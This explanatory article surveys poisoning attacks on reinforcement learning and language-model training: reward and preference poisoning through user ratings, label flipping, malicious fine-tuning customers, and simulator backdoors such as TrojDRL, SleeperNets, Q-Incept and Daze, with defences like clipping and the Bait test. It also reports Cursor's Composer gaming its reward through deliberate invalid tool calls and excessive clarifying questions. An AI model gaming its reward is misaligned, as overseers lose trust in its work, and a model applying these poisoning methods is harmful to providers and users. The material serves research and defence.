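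An earlier version of the work, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), describes tests with a fixed total budget. In MountainCar, the agent trained for 240,000 steps and the attacker could change each reward by at most 3. In HalfCheetah, the agent trained for 600,000 steps and the limit per reward was 50. Unless the total budget was too small, the agents mostly took actions close to the attacker's target actions.

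Another attack that also raised the reward for target actions did worse, because it changed every reward and used up its budget early. The agent then received true rewards and could correct its policy. With penalties alone, the agent had largely stopped trying other actions by the time the budget ran out, so it would take a long time to discover that they were better. If an agent takes non-target actions in 5% of 240,000 steps, penalties of 3 add up to 36,000, compared with 720,000 for changing every reward by 3.

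However, the individual changes were large. In standard MountainCar every step earns −1, so a penalty of 3 is three times the size of the normal reward. An attacker who doesn't know the task also can't calculate how large B has to be. If B is too small, the target policy is not the best one even under the false rewards, and the attack fails.

Attackers with simpler aims may need to change fewer rewards. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn poor policies by corrupting rewards at a small fraction of training steps, again without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers agents that learn from stored data, which the attacker edits without having to intervene during training.

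### Bounding and checking rewards

The simplest defence is to reject or clip rewards outside the legitimate range. In standard MountainCar, every step earns −1, so a range check would catch a reward of −4. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) combines clipping with a filter for statistically unusual rewards to protect an agent that controls a simulated radio network. Tashman and Cherkaoui report that this maintained the network's performance under attack. They chose it because many other defences need heavy computation or access to several environments.

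Clipping can't remove false rewards that fall within the normal range. If legitimate rewards run from 0 to 1, the false averages of 0.5 and 0.9 in the two-action example would both pass unchanged. A filter that learns what is normal during the attack may also learn from poisoned rewards.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is far better than the others. A gap of 0.6 between two actions resists an attacker whose limit, c, is below 0.3, and a gap of 2 resists any c below 1. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't stop an attacker who can write any number into the reward log, because that attacker has no limit.

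Another option is to verify some rewards against a source the attacker doesn't control. The parcel robot's owner could ask people whether their parcels arrived. Checking 100 rewards at random has a better than 99% chance of finding a false one if the attacker has altered 5% of them, but only about a 10% chance if the attacker has altered 0.1%. The most efficient attacks alter fewer rewards as the agent adopts the behaviour the attacker wants, so the owner should start checking early in training. Some rewards have no independent record, though. A company can confirm that a user clicked on a video, but not that the click was sincere.

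Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit the damage without checking any rewards. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead by some margin. In the two-action example, with a margin of 0.1, the smallest change turns rewards of 1.0 and 0.4 into 0.65 and 0.75. (The paper measures the size of a change by Euclidean distance, so the attacker splits it equally between the two.)

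An agent that knows the margin can suspect an attack when the gap between the rewards is exactly 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.65 + x and 0.75 − x, for any x of zero or more. Always picking the second action would earn 0.75 − x, which could be very low. If the agent instead picks each action half the time, x cancels out and its average reward is 0.70 whatever the attacker did. That is worse than the 1.0 it could have earned without an attack, but better than the 0.4 it would get from the attacker's policy.

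This defence depends on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. An attacker who expects the defence can use a wider margin than the agent considers suspicious, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. The method also assumes a finite task with known transition probabilities. In some tasks, the worst-case result is lower than the return from the attacker's policy.

### Who could reach a real reward

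Many companies take rewards from their users' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues mention clicks, purchases and viewing time in recommendation systems, and user sentiment or conversation length in chatbots. If a chatbot compliments a hostile user and the user replies angrily, the system may record a negative reward. Rakhsha and colleagues imagine a seller who fakes purchases and reviews so that a shopping site learns to promote the seller's product. In language-model training, an attacker could give dishonest ratings, a threat that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines.

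Dishonest users have much less power than most of the attackers in these papers. U2 and the attack by Xu and Singh need no prior knowledge of the task, but both assume an attacker who can watch each training step and rewrite any reward. A dishonest user controls only the rewards from their own activity, which other users' rewards may outweigh. An employee with access to the training system, an intruder who has taken over the scoring program, or the supplier of a simulator could do more. Someone with that much access might be able to replace the agent's policy directly, although a few altered numbers in a log may be harder to notice.

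There is much stronger evidence that reward poisoning works than that anyone has used it in a real attack. Xu and Singh, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, and Tashman and Cherkaoui all ran their tests in simulation, and the dishonest seller is hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues give one real example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. Tay shows that users will deliberately corrupt a system that learns from them, but the paper does not establish that they did it by changing a numerical reward. None of these papers documents an attack on a deployed agent's numerical rewards, so the case for taking reward poisoning seriously rests on what an attacker with access could do.

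A text filter between the environment and any of these agents would have received only numbers, such as a poisoned reward of 0.9 instead of the true 0.4.

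## User ratings and customer-supplied rewards in language-model training

Ordinary users already supply the rewards for at least one widely used AI product, the code editor Cursor. Its built-in coding agent runs on a model called Composer. In March 2026 the company explained that it trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this method real-time reinforcement learning in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

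### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated software projects. A simulation can reproduce a computer closely, but users are much harder to imitate, so Cursor also trains its model, Composer, on real sessions. The editor records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, engineers run benchmarks to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.

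Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

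0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data.

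Cursor says that it also trained the model Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of how people use its tools. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### When the model exploited the reward

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

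A second flaw was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model was not penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

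The model found both flaws during ordinary training, with no outside attacker involved. But the episodes show that users' behaviour, and the rules for recording it, can change the model's weights within hours, and a malicious user could try to change them the same way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more trouble getting away with such tricks with real users than in a simulation. People who want working code complain when they don't get it, so each trick effectively becomes a bug report. This is a good argument about honest users, but a hostile user would praise the bad answer. Some people also praise bad answers without meaning to attack anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after a jailbreak had made the model misbehave.

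### What an ordinary user controls

Most research on poisoned preference data assumes an attacker who can write both the question and the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a much weaker attacker, a normal user of a chatbot whose provider trains on ratings. This user chooses the prompt and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, but the model writes the answer.

Ratings can only reinforce what the model says, so the user first prompts it to say something false some of the time. In one experiment, the user tried to convince the model that an imaginary animal called a wag exists. The user asked the model to choose at random between two statements, one describing the animal and one saying that there is no such species, then upvoted the false statement and downvoted the true one.

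A filter could read these prompts but would have little reason to block them, because asking a chatbot to pick one of two sentences is a legitimate request from a legitimate user. The harm comes from the rating the user gives the response.

### Why a coin toss works best

The attacker needs a false answer that the model gives only some of the time. The attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives has almost no effect because that answer can't become much more likely.

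A simple calculation for a choice between two answers shows the trade-off. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. The number of times the attacker can upvote it is proportional to p. Each upvote moves the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − p, the room left for the answer to become more likely. The total effect is proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so the same number of attempts has roughly 1/25 of the effect.

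Hillel and colleagues checked that models produce the false statement at a useful rate when a user asks for a random choice. GPT-5 produced it 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model used in the main experiments, produced it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. At 68%, p(1 − p) is still 0.22.

The model must also give the false answer to ordinary questions that do not request a random choice. One version of the attack therefore adds the target question to the end of the prompt, so that the upvoted answer follows the question later users will ask. This makes the model more likely to associate the answer with that question.

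### Two ways to train on ratings

Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers that users have marked good or bad. KTO compares the model with a reference copy frozen at the start of training. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the copy. If an answer has become twice as likely, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Training pushes the scores of upvoted answers above a baseline and those of downvoted answers below it. The baseline is the average score of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The push weakens once a score is far on the right side of the baseline.

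Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same score but learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, it raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. Neither method needs the separate reward model used in standard RLHF.

### What the attack achieved

In the standard experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of which were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ordinary preference data. They simulated the attacker's ratings and did not attack a live service.

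The first experiment measured an upper bound by letting the attacker write false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Training on preferences can therefore change what a model states as fact, as well as its tone and style.

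The results were weaker for an ordinary user, who can't write the answers. The table gives the share of poisoned answers after KTO training on the standard mix of 2,000 examples. Each multiple-choice question had two options.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal, random choice only | 51% (5% before) | Original answers returned |
| Imaginary animal, target question added | 65% (5% before) | Original answers returned |
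| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Original answers returned |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. Results of 51% and 53% therefore show only that the model no longer favoured the correct option. The 65% and 80.7% figures are better evidence that it had come to favour the false one. For false news, though, the untrained model already chose the poisoned option in about a third of cases.

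The result for insecure code is the most worrying because it appeared in open-ended answers, which are what people use coding assistants for. The poisoned code skipped checking that a website is genuine before exchanging data with it. Programmers sometimes skip this check themselves, and a model can write code with or without it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack only had to make the model favour one familiar pattern over another, which is easier than replacing something it has learned.

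False facts rarely persisted in open-ended answers. The model went back to its original answers even after tests with up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the false content.

The difference from the 93% with privileged access probably comes from the training prompts. A privileged attacker can pair the bare question with the false answer, but an ordinary user's examples all contain an odd request to choose at random. The model may therefore learn to give the false answer only when that request is present.

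DPO was also less vulnerable than KTO. With the same share of poisoned data, the false option appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and the false claim in 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% or 65% seen under KTO. The provider's choice of training method may therefore considerably affect how vulnerable a model is.

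### Can honest users outvote an attacker?

In one test, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 clean ones. After training, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. This suggests that millions of honest ratings may not outweigh a few malicious ones, as providers often assume they will.

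This probably happens because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones concern other matters and mostly don't counteract them. The test's main limitation is that the clean data came from a general collection, not from people asking about the same financial news. If thousands of honest users had asked about that news and upvoted accurate answers, their ratings would have worked against the attack.

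The simplified Tab reward shows how much the subject matters. Suppose honest users accept an insecure suggestion 20% of the time. Showing it earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, so the model learns to hold it back. If attackers who always accept make up more than 6.25% of the people who see the suggestion, the overall acceptance rate passes 25% and the model learns to show it. For a task that programmers perform a million times a day, that means more than 62,500 malicious acceptances. For an obscure software library with 100 daily requests, seven would be enough. (Tab's real reward is more complicated, and a single rare case would have a weak effect on the weights.)

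Honest users' ratings therefore protect popular subjects better than obscure ones. An attacker who wants to promote an insecure setting in a little-used program, or a false claim about a small company, faces much less opposition than one who wants to change the model's answers about Paris.

### From a small model to a production system

Nobody has shown that this attack works on a commercial product. Hillel and colleagues tested it on open models with about 7 billion parameters, using a small set of false claims and training runs that took less than an hour on one chip. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. A provider could limit how many ratings one account contributes, discard near-identical prompts, or ignore ratings on prompts that dictate the answer. It would also be easy to spot one account making two hundred requests for a random choice.

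An attacker could respond by using many accounts and varying the wording. In the experiments, varied wording made no significant difference to the attack's results in multiple-choice tests and slightly improved them in open-ended ones.

Cursor's system also differs from a chatbot with rating buttons because its measures include whether code stays in a project and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. A hostile user would have to keep bad code and act pleased with it, which takes more effort than clicking a rating button but is not difficult. Cursor's need for large batches suggests that a few such sessions would have little effect on Composer as a whole, though they could have a larger effect on one obscure task.

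Benchmarks run before each release can miss a targeted attack. They would reveal an attack that makes the model worse at everything, but the poisoned models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored about the same as before on general knowledge. A provider would find the change only by testing the claim or coding habit that the attacker chose.

Frequent releases could also help an attacker. In a system that updates several times a day, the attacker can see whether the ratings are working and adjust them. If one update makes the false answer more common in ordinary conversations, the attacker can upvote it there without a contrived prompt. The size of this effect is unknown because Hillel and colleagues tested separate training runs, not a system that keeps learning from its own users.

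### Flipping stored preferences

Another attacker might gain access to a preference data set after people have rated the answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from May 2026, examines how many labels such an attacker must flip to make DPO produce a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker can only switch which of two existing answers is labelled "preferred", and can't add or rewrite any text.

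The effect of a flip is usually hard to predict because it depends on the model's current weights. The paper shows that this difficulty disappears for log-linear policies, a simple class in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. For a given pair, the correct label pushes the weights one way, in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong preference. The flipped label pushes them the other way, in proportion to the probability of the right preference. Those two probabilities add up to 1. Replacing one label with the other therefore changes the total push by the same amount at every stage of training:

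v = β(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and β is a DPO setting that scales the strength of each comparison.

Choosing which labels to flip then becomes a vector-sum problem. Let g be the total gradient that the clean data would produce if the model were already at the attacker's target policy. The attacker needs a set of flips that together add −g to this gradient, so that training does not move the model away from the target. Finding the smallest such set is hard in general, and the paper offers two approximate methods. One searches for the fewest flips and is practical only for small data sets. The other allows a fixed number of flips and repeatedly picks the one that best matches the remaining difference from −g.

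The same geometry sets a minimum number of flips for an attack. If no feature vector is longer than 1, one flip contributes at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 10, the minimum is 50. If the vectors point in many different directions, flips reinforce each other less, so the attacker needs more. For some data sets, the paper's method can prove that no attack within a given limit on flips succeeds. A provider could use such a proof as a guarantee, but only for the simple policies it covers.

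The experiments were small. On data from Stanford Human Preferences, a public collection of ratings, both methods found the same 7 flips among 50 comparisons. After retraining on the altered labels, the policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The researchers had built the target by choosing 7 flips first, so they knew that an attack existed. A real attacker may have an aim that no combination of available flips can achieve. For neural networks, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the attacker can't just add up the flips' effects in advance.

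Earlier theory by Nika and colleagues, which the paper summarises, found that an attacker who adds new preference pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original data set. The theory concerns an attacker who wants to impose a whole policy that conflicts with the existing data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 poisoned examples were enough among 10,000 clean ones, but Hillel and colleagues changed the model's answers on only one narrow subject, which the clean data barely covered.

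### Customers who supply the reward

Replacing human ratings with an automatic checker does not remove the risk. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning about 2% of the training tasks, without changing the checker.

Some companies also offer reinforcement learning as a service. The customer provides the tasks and the reward function, while the provider runs the model, sends its answers to the customer for scoring, and updates the weights. A business can therefore adapt a model to its own work without owning the hardware. The customer also has much more power than a chatbot user, because the customer sets every reward.

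A malicious customer could reward harmful answers until the model stops refusing dangerous requests. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) did this on Tinker, a commercial training service, and put the cost at as little as $20. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model that normally refuses such requests. Its average harmfulness score on three safety benchmarks, as judged by a second model, rose from about 2 to 67. A customer could also cause some of this damage accidentally with a badly designed reward.

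In this case the agent's owner is the customer, who wants the model that results and so is not a victim in the usual sense. The attack endangers the provider, whose servers then run a harmful model, and anyone the customer uses it against.

### Testing the reward function with bait

The reward function runs on the customer's side, so the provider can't inspect it and sees only the numbers it returns. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a defence that tests the function by sending it answers the provider already knows are bad.

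The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the main experiments, each group has 24 answers. The provider replaces 6 of them with bait: openly harmful answers from a separate model trained to produce them. The customer receives all 24 without knowing which are bait. When the scores come back, the provider calculates

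δ = average reward of the bait − average reward of the other answers

An honest customer's reward function should give bait low scores. If the bait averages 8 points and the model's own answers average 1, the difference, δ, is 7, and the customer is probably rewarding harm. If δ is zero or higher, the provider reverses the sign of all the rewards in the group, so the model learns to avoid what the customer tried to encourage. The provider leaves the bait out of the weight update.

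Huang and colleagues tested Bait on their own system, because Tinker doesn't let customers change the steps that Bait modifies. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. One task in five was harmful, and the rest came from a simple arithmetic card game. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored. Training without Bait left the model with a harmfulness score of 28.6. With Bait, the score was 6.8, about the same as before training. Accuracy at the card game was 95.7% with Bait and 91.9% without.

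False alarms were much more common early in training, when Bait flagged about 75% of the harmless groups. The model failed almost every card game at that stage, so its answers and the bait all scored zero and δ was zero. These false alarms did little damage because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. They became rarer as the model improved and its answers began to outscore the bait.

The defence was less reliable on longer tasks. In a simulated online shop, it reduced the average harmfulness score from 61.1 to 22.0, but results varied widely between runs. In a text-based household simulation, the average fell from 59.4 to 14.5, again with wide variation. Bait increased computing time by 3.8% but memory use by 47%, mainly because the provider also has to keep the bait model running.

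### An attacker who expects the bait

A customer who knows about Bait could try to give the bait low scores and reward only the model's own harmful answers, but the two are difficult to tell apart. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who assumes that the most harmful answers are bait and sets their rewards to zero.

This tactic raised the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5% to 30%, but the model did not become more harmful. Some of the answers the attacker zeroed were the model's own, and these were the ones the attacker wanted to reinforce. Even without a defence, the tactic reduced the final harmfulness score from 28.6 to 18.9.

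Bait works better against the adaptive attack with six bait answers in each group than with one. With six, the score was 6.2 under the adaptive attack and 6.9 under the ordinary one. With one, the scores were 13.7 and 6.1 respectively. An attacker facing a single bait answer needs to set only one reward to zero, and so loses less of the useful signal. A provider who tested Bait only against the ordinary attack might mistakenly choose one bait answer.

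The paper also proves a limit on how often Bait misses an ordinary attack. If C is the largest possible reward, b is the expected gap between the bait and the other answers, and n is the smaller of the number of bait answers and the number of others, the probability of a miss is at most

2 exp(−nb²/2C²)

With 6 bait answers and a 7-point gap on a 10-point scale, this works out at 46%. The guarantee is loose, so the measured rate of under 10% is more informative.

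Huang and colleagues tested only one kind of adaptive attacker, who relies on the reward scores to find the bait. The bait comes from a different model, so its vocabulary, length or style might also distinguish it from the model's own answers. A customer could train a classifier to recognise the bait, and would then give zero reward to fewer of those answers.

Bait can also reveal only the kinds of harm that the provider thought to include. For example, a customer's reward function might favour working code with a subtle security flaw. It might score openly harmful bait at zero and the flawed code at 10, and δ would be negative. To catch this customer, the provider would need bait with similar flaws.

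A chatbot provider could adapt the idea to user ratings by occasionally showing users answers it knows to be wrong and giving less weight to ratings from those who upvote them. Attackers who rate other answers honestly would be hard to catch this way, and every test would show users a false answer they might believe.

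## A malicious simulator that plants a backdoor

A company that calculates every reward itself can still train a compromised agent if someone else wrote the simulator. Robots do much of their learning in simulation because trial and error on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Many developers use a simulator from an outside supplier or train on a cloud service. The simulator receives the agent's actions and returns the next state, so whoever wrote it controls the transition channel.

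### Changing how the world responds

In earlier research on environment poisoning, the attacker changes the training environment until the behaviour they want becomes the best policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) showed that an attacker who can alter rewards and transitions can teach an agent any target policy under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), has separate theorems for rewards and transitions.

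In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed how the environment responds to the agent's actions, rather than the rewards. They pointed out that a robot may compute its reward from sensors inside its own body, where an outsider can't reach it, so the environment's responses are easier to tamper with.

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the task's dynamics or the learning algorithm. The attacker adjusts the simulator's settings and watches what the agent does. One test used LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft should land between two flags. The attacker could change the wind every 80 episodes and wanted the craft to hover by the right-hand flag without landing. Within two rounds of changes, an agent using the DQN algorithm flew almost exactly as the attacker wanted, and it still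 hovered when the wind returned to normal. In a second test, the attacker changed the height of the ground on a hilly grid. Even the version of the attack that changed the environment least had altered about 40% of the settings by the time it fully succeeded.

These attacks make the agent misbehave all the time, so an owner who tests the spacecraft once will see that it doesn't land. A backdoor avoids this problem because the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears.

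### What a backdoor has to achieve

Suppose an attacker wants the parcel robot to drive forward at full speed whenever it sees a printed cross. The cross is the trigger, and driving at full speed is the target action, a⁺. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and let π⁺ be the poisoned policy. The attack's success is

average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), over normal states s

At 90%, the robot picks the target action nine times out of ten when the cross appears, even at the top of a staircase.

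The attacker also wants to conceal the backdoor. If π is the policy that the same training would have produced without an attack, the attacker tries to minimise

average of |V^π⁺(s) − V^π(s)|, over normal states s

Both values come from the original task, with no trigger present. Researchers usually report the benign return instead and compare it with the return of an unpoisoned agent. This comparison measures how well the finished agent hides its backdoor, not how easily someone watching the training would notice the tampering.

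The attacker's two aims can conflict, because a higher poisoning rate gives the agent more practice at obeying the trigger but also disrupts its training for its real task.

### Planting a backdoor with rewards

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) described what they believed was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. The attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel patch onto a small share of the agent's training game frames. For each stamped frame, the attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't.

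Stamping the patch on 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor. Across six Atari games, poisoned agents chose the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a poisoned agent lost a life after an average of 24 stamped frames, compared with 723 for an unpoisoned agent.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. One supplies a tampered environment and can change only what the agent sees and the rewards it receives. The other is a dishonest training company, which can also override the agent's actions during training to make sure it tries the target action often enough. In Breakout, the first attack worked almost as well as the second. Malicious environments have therefore been part of research on these backdoors from the start, though in this version of the threat the environment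 also issues the rewards.

Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 don't work in every task. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives an example with two actions. The target action ends the episode at once and earns nothing. The other action earns 1 at every later step, which is worth 9 in total if γ is 0.9. When the trigger appears, the attacker's rewards make the target action worth 1 and the other action worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent takes the other action. To change that, the attacker would need rewards larger than ±4.5, or larger than ±49.5 if γ is 0.99.

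A fixed bonus for each trigger can also make the backdoor easier to detect, because the agent may learn to take a longer route that passes more triggers.

### Inner-loop and outer-loop access

To set the right reward, the attacker needs to know what each action led to, and that depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with inner-loop access changes data while the agent is acting, and has to decide at each step without seeing what comes next. An attacker with outer-loop access waits until an episode is over and edits the stored record before the training algorithm uses it. TrojDRL needs only inner-loop access.

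Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, in *SleeperNets*, introduced the outer-loop attacker. Their attack picks a few steps from each finished episode, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and replaces the reward with

r = (1 if the action was a⁺, otherwise 0) − γV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the attacker's estimate of what the agent went on to earn, calculated from the rest of the record. Subtracting it offsets the rewards that follow the action. In the two-action example, refusing earns 0 − 9 now and 9 later, for a total of 0, while obeying earns a total of 1. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward for the previous step, so that the agent has no reason to seek out or avoid triggers.

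This attack worked every time in tests on six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and stock trading. The poisoned agents earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. However, the formula can produce rewards that the unmodified environment would never give, such as the −9 in an example where real rewards run from 0 to 1. In the Atari game Q*bert, which also has rewards between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from about −5 to +6. A simple range check would detect these values, and training software often clips rewards anyway.

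### Rewriting what the agent did

Rathbun and colleagues proposed an attack called Q-Incept in response to this problem. It keeps every reward within the normal range by also changing the recorded actions. The attacker trains a separate network to estimate how good each action was. When an action turned out well, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then trains on false records in which taking the target action after seeing the trigger led to a good result.

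In the example with two actions, the attacker falsely records that the target action led to the steady stream of rewards worth 9. The attacker also adds an immediate reward of 1, the highest the task allows, so obeying appears to be worth 10, while refusing is worth at most 9.

The table shows attack success when every attack had to keep its rewards within the normal range. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network, and Highway Merge is a simplified driving task.

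| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Clipping rewards therefore defends well against the older attacks in some tasks but is useless in others. In Breakout the target action was to stand still, which a player can often do for several steps without harm, so a small reward is enough to make the agent do it. Q-Incept depends on rewriting the actions, and its success on CAGE-2 fell below 5% without that step.

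Later outer-loop attacks still require the attacker to adjust the rewards. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports near-100% success on 12 Atari games for one such attack, which uses less visible triggers.

Researchers disagree, even within one research group, about how much access the outer loop requires. The SleeperNets paper argues that an outer-loop attacker needs no more access than an inner-loop one, since both have to break into the training system. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the outer-loop attacker more invasive, because editing stored data often requires malware with access to the training machine's memory. Each position makes sense for a different attacker. Someone who controls the training server can reach everything, while someone who only wrote the simulator never sees the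 stored data.

### Daze: a backdoor without rewards

Widely used robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in an action and return a state, and the customer's software then calculates the reward. An attacker who writes such a simulator can't change the rewards, as TrojDRL and SleeperNets require, or read them to learn which actions turned out well, as Q-Incept requires. The attacker may not even know the customer's task.

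Daze, which Rathbun and colleagues published in February 2026, works under these restrictions. It uses a fact that holds for almost any task, which is that acting at random is a bad idea. The modified simulator behaves as follows:

| What the agent sees | What the agent does | What the simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| A normal state | Any action | Carries it out, and occasionally adds the trigger to the next state |
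| The trigger | The target action | Removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again |
| The trigger | Any other action | Carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the agent chooses |

An agent that has ignored the trigger is "dazed". It still receives observations and picks actions, but its actions have no effect. The simulator marks the states in this period, for example with visual noise, to distinguish them from normal ones. Its physics and reward function don't change, so the agent earns low rewards while dazed because it is performing badly.

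The simulator never carries out the target action after a trigger. If the parcel robot sees the cross at the top of a staircase and chooses full speed, the cross disappears and the robot is still at the top of the stairs. It learns that full speed is a safe response to the cross. In a real building the policy controls the motors directly, so the robot drives down the stairs.

Q-Incept achieves a similar effect by falsifying the agent's records. Daze acts while the agent is interacting with the simulator, so it needs only inner-loop access. It doesn't need to predict which actions will turn out well, because an agent that complies chooses its next action itself.

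### Why obeying becomes the best policy

Suppose the robot can expect a return of 10 from its current position if it acts normally. If it has to make several random moves first, its expected return is 6. When the trigger appears, the robot takes the target action with probability p. Its expected return is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

This is highest when p = 1, so training pushes the robot towards always obeying. The same calculation works for any task in which random moves lower the return, so the attacker doesn't need to know the numbers.

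In the practical version, obeying has a slightly lower value because the robot uses up one step without moving. If γ is 0.99 and that step gives no reward, the value of obeying drops from 10 to 9.9, which is still far better than 6.

The backdoor also doesn't interfere with the robot's normal work. If triggers appear at 1% of steps, a robot that always refuses can expect 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 9.96 over the next step, while one that always obeys can expect 10, the same as without triggers. The obedient robot therefore has no reason to avoid places where triggers appear or to change its route.

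Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about a policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return there:

- It always takes the target action when it sees the trigger.
- In normal states, it is also an optimal policy for the original task.

Both theorems assume that choosing actions at random is never part of an optimal policy. The first follows because a policy that sometimes refuses will sometimes have to act at random, so it cannot be optimal. The second follows from the first. An optimal policy always obeys, so it never enters the dazed period. Apart from the triggers, the simulator then behaves exactly like the honest version, so the policy's actions outside the triggers are also optimal in the original task.

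The assumption fails in some states of ordinary tasks, such as when a robot reaches a pillar and it may not matter whether it goes left or right. The attack should still work if random moves would do harm later in the dazed period. A task in which random moves never matter would be immune, but there would be little reason to train an agent for it.

The theorems apply to optimal policies, which real training only approximates. They also assume that triggered states never occur naturally. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the attack works in practice.

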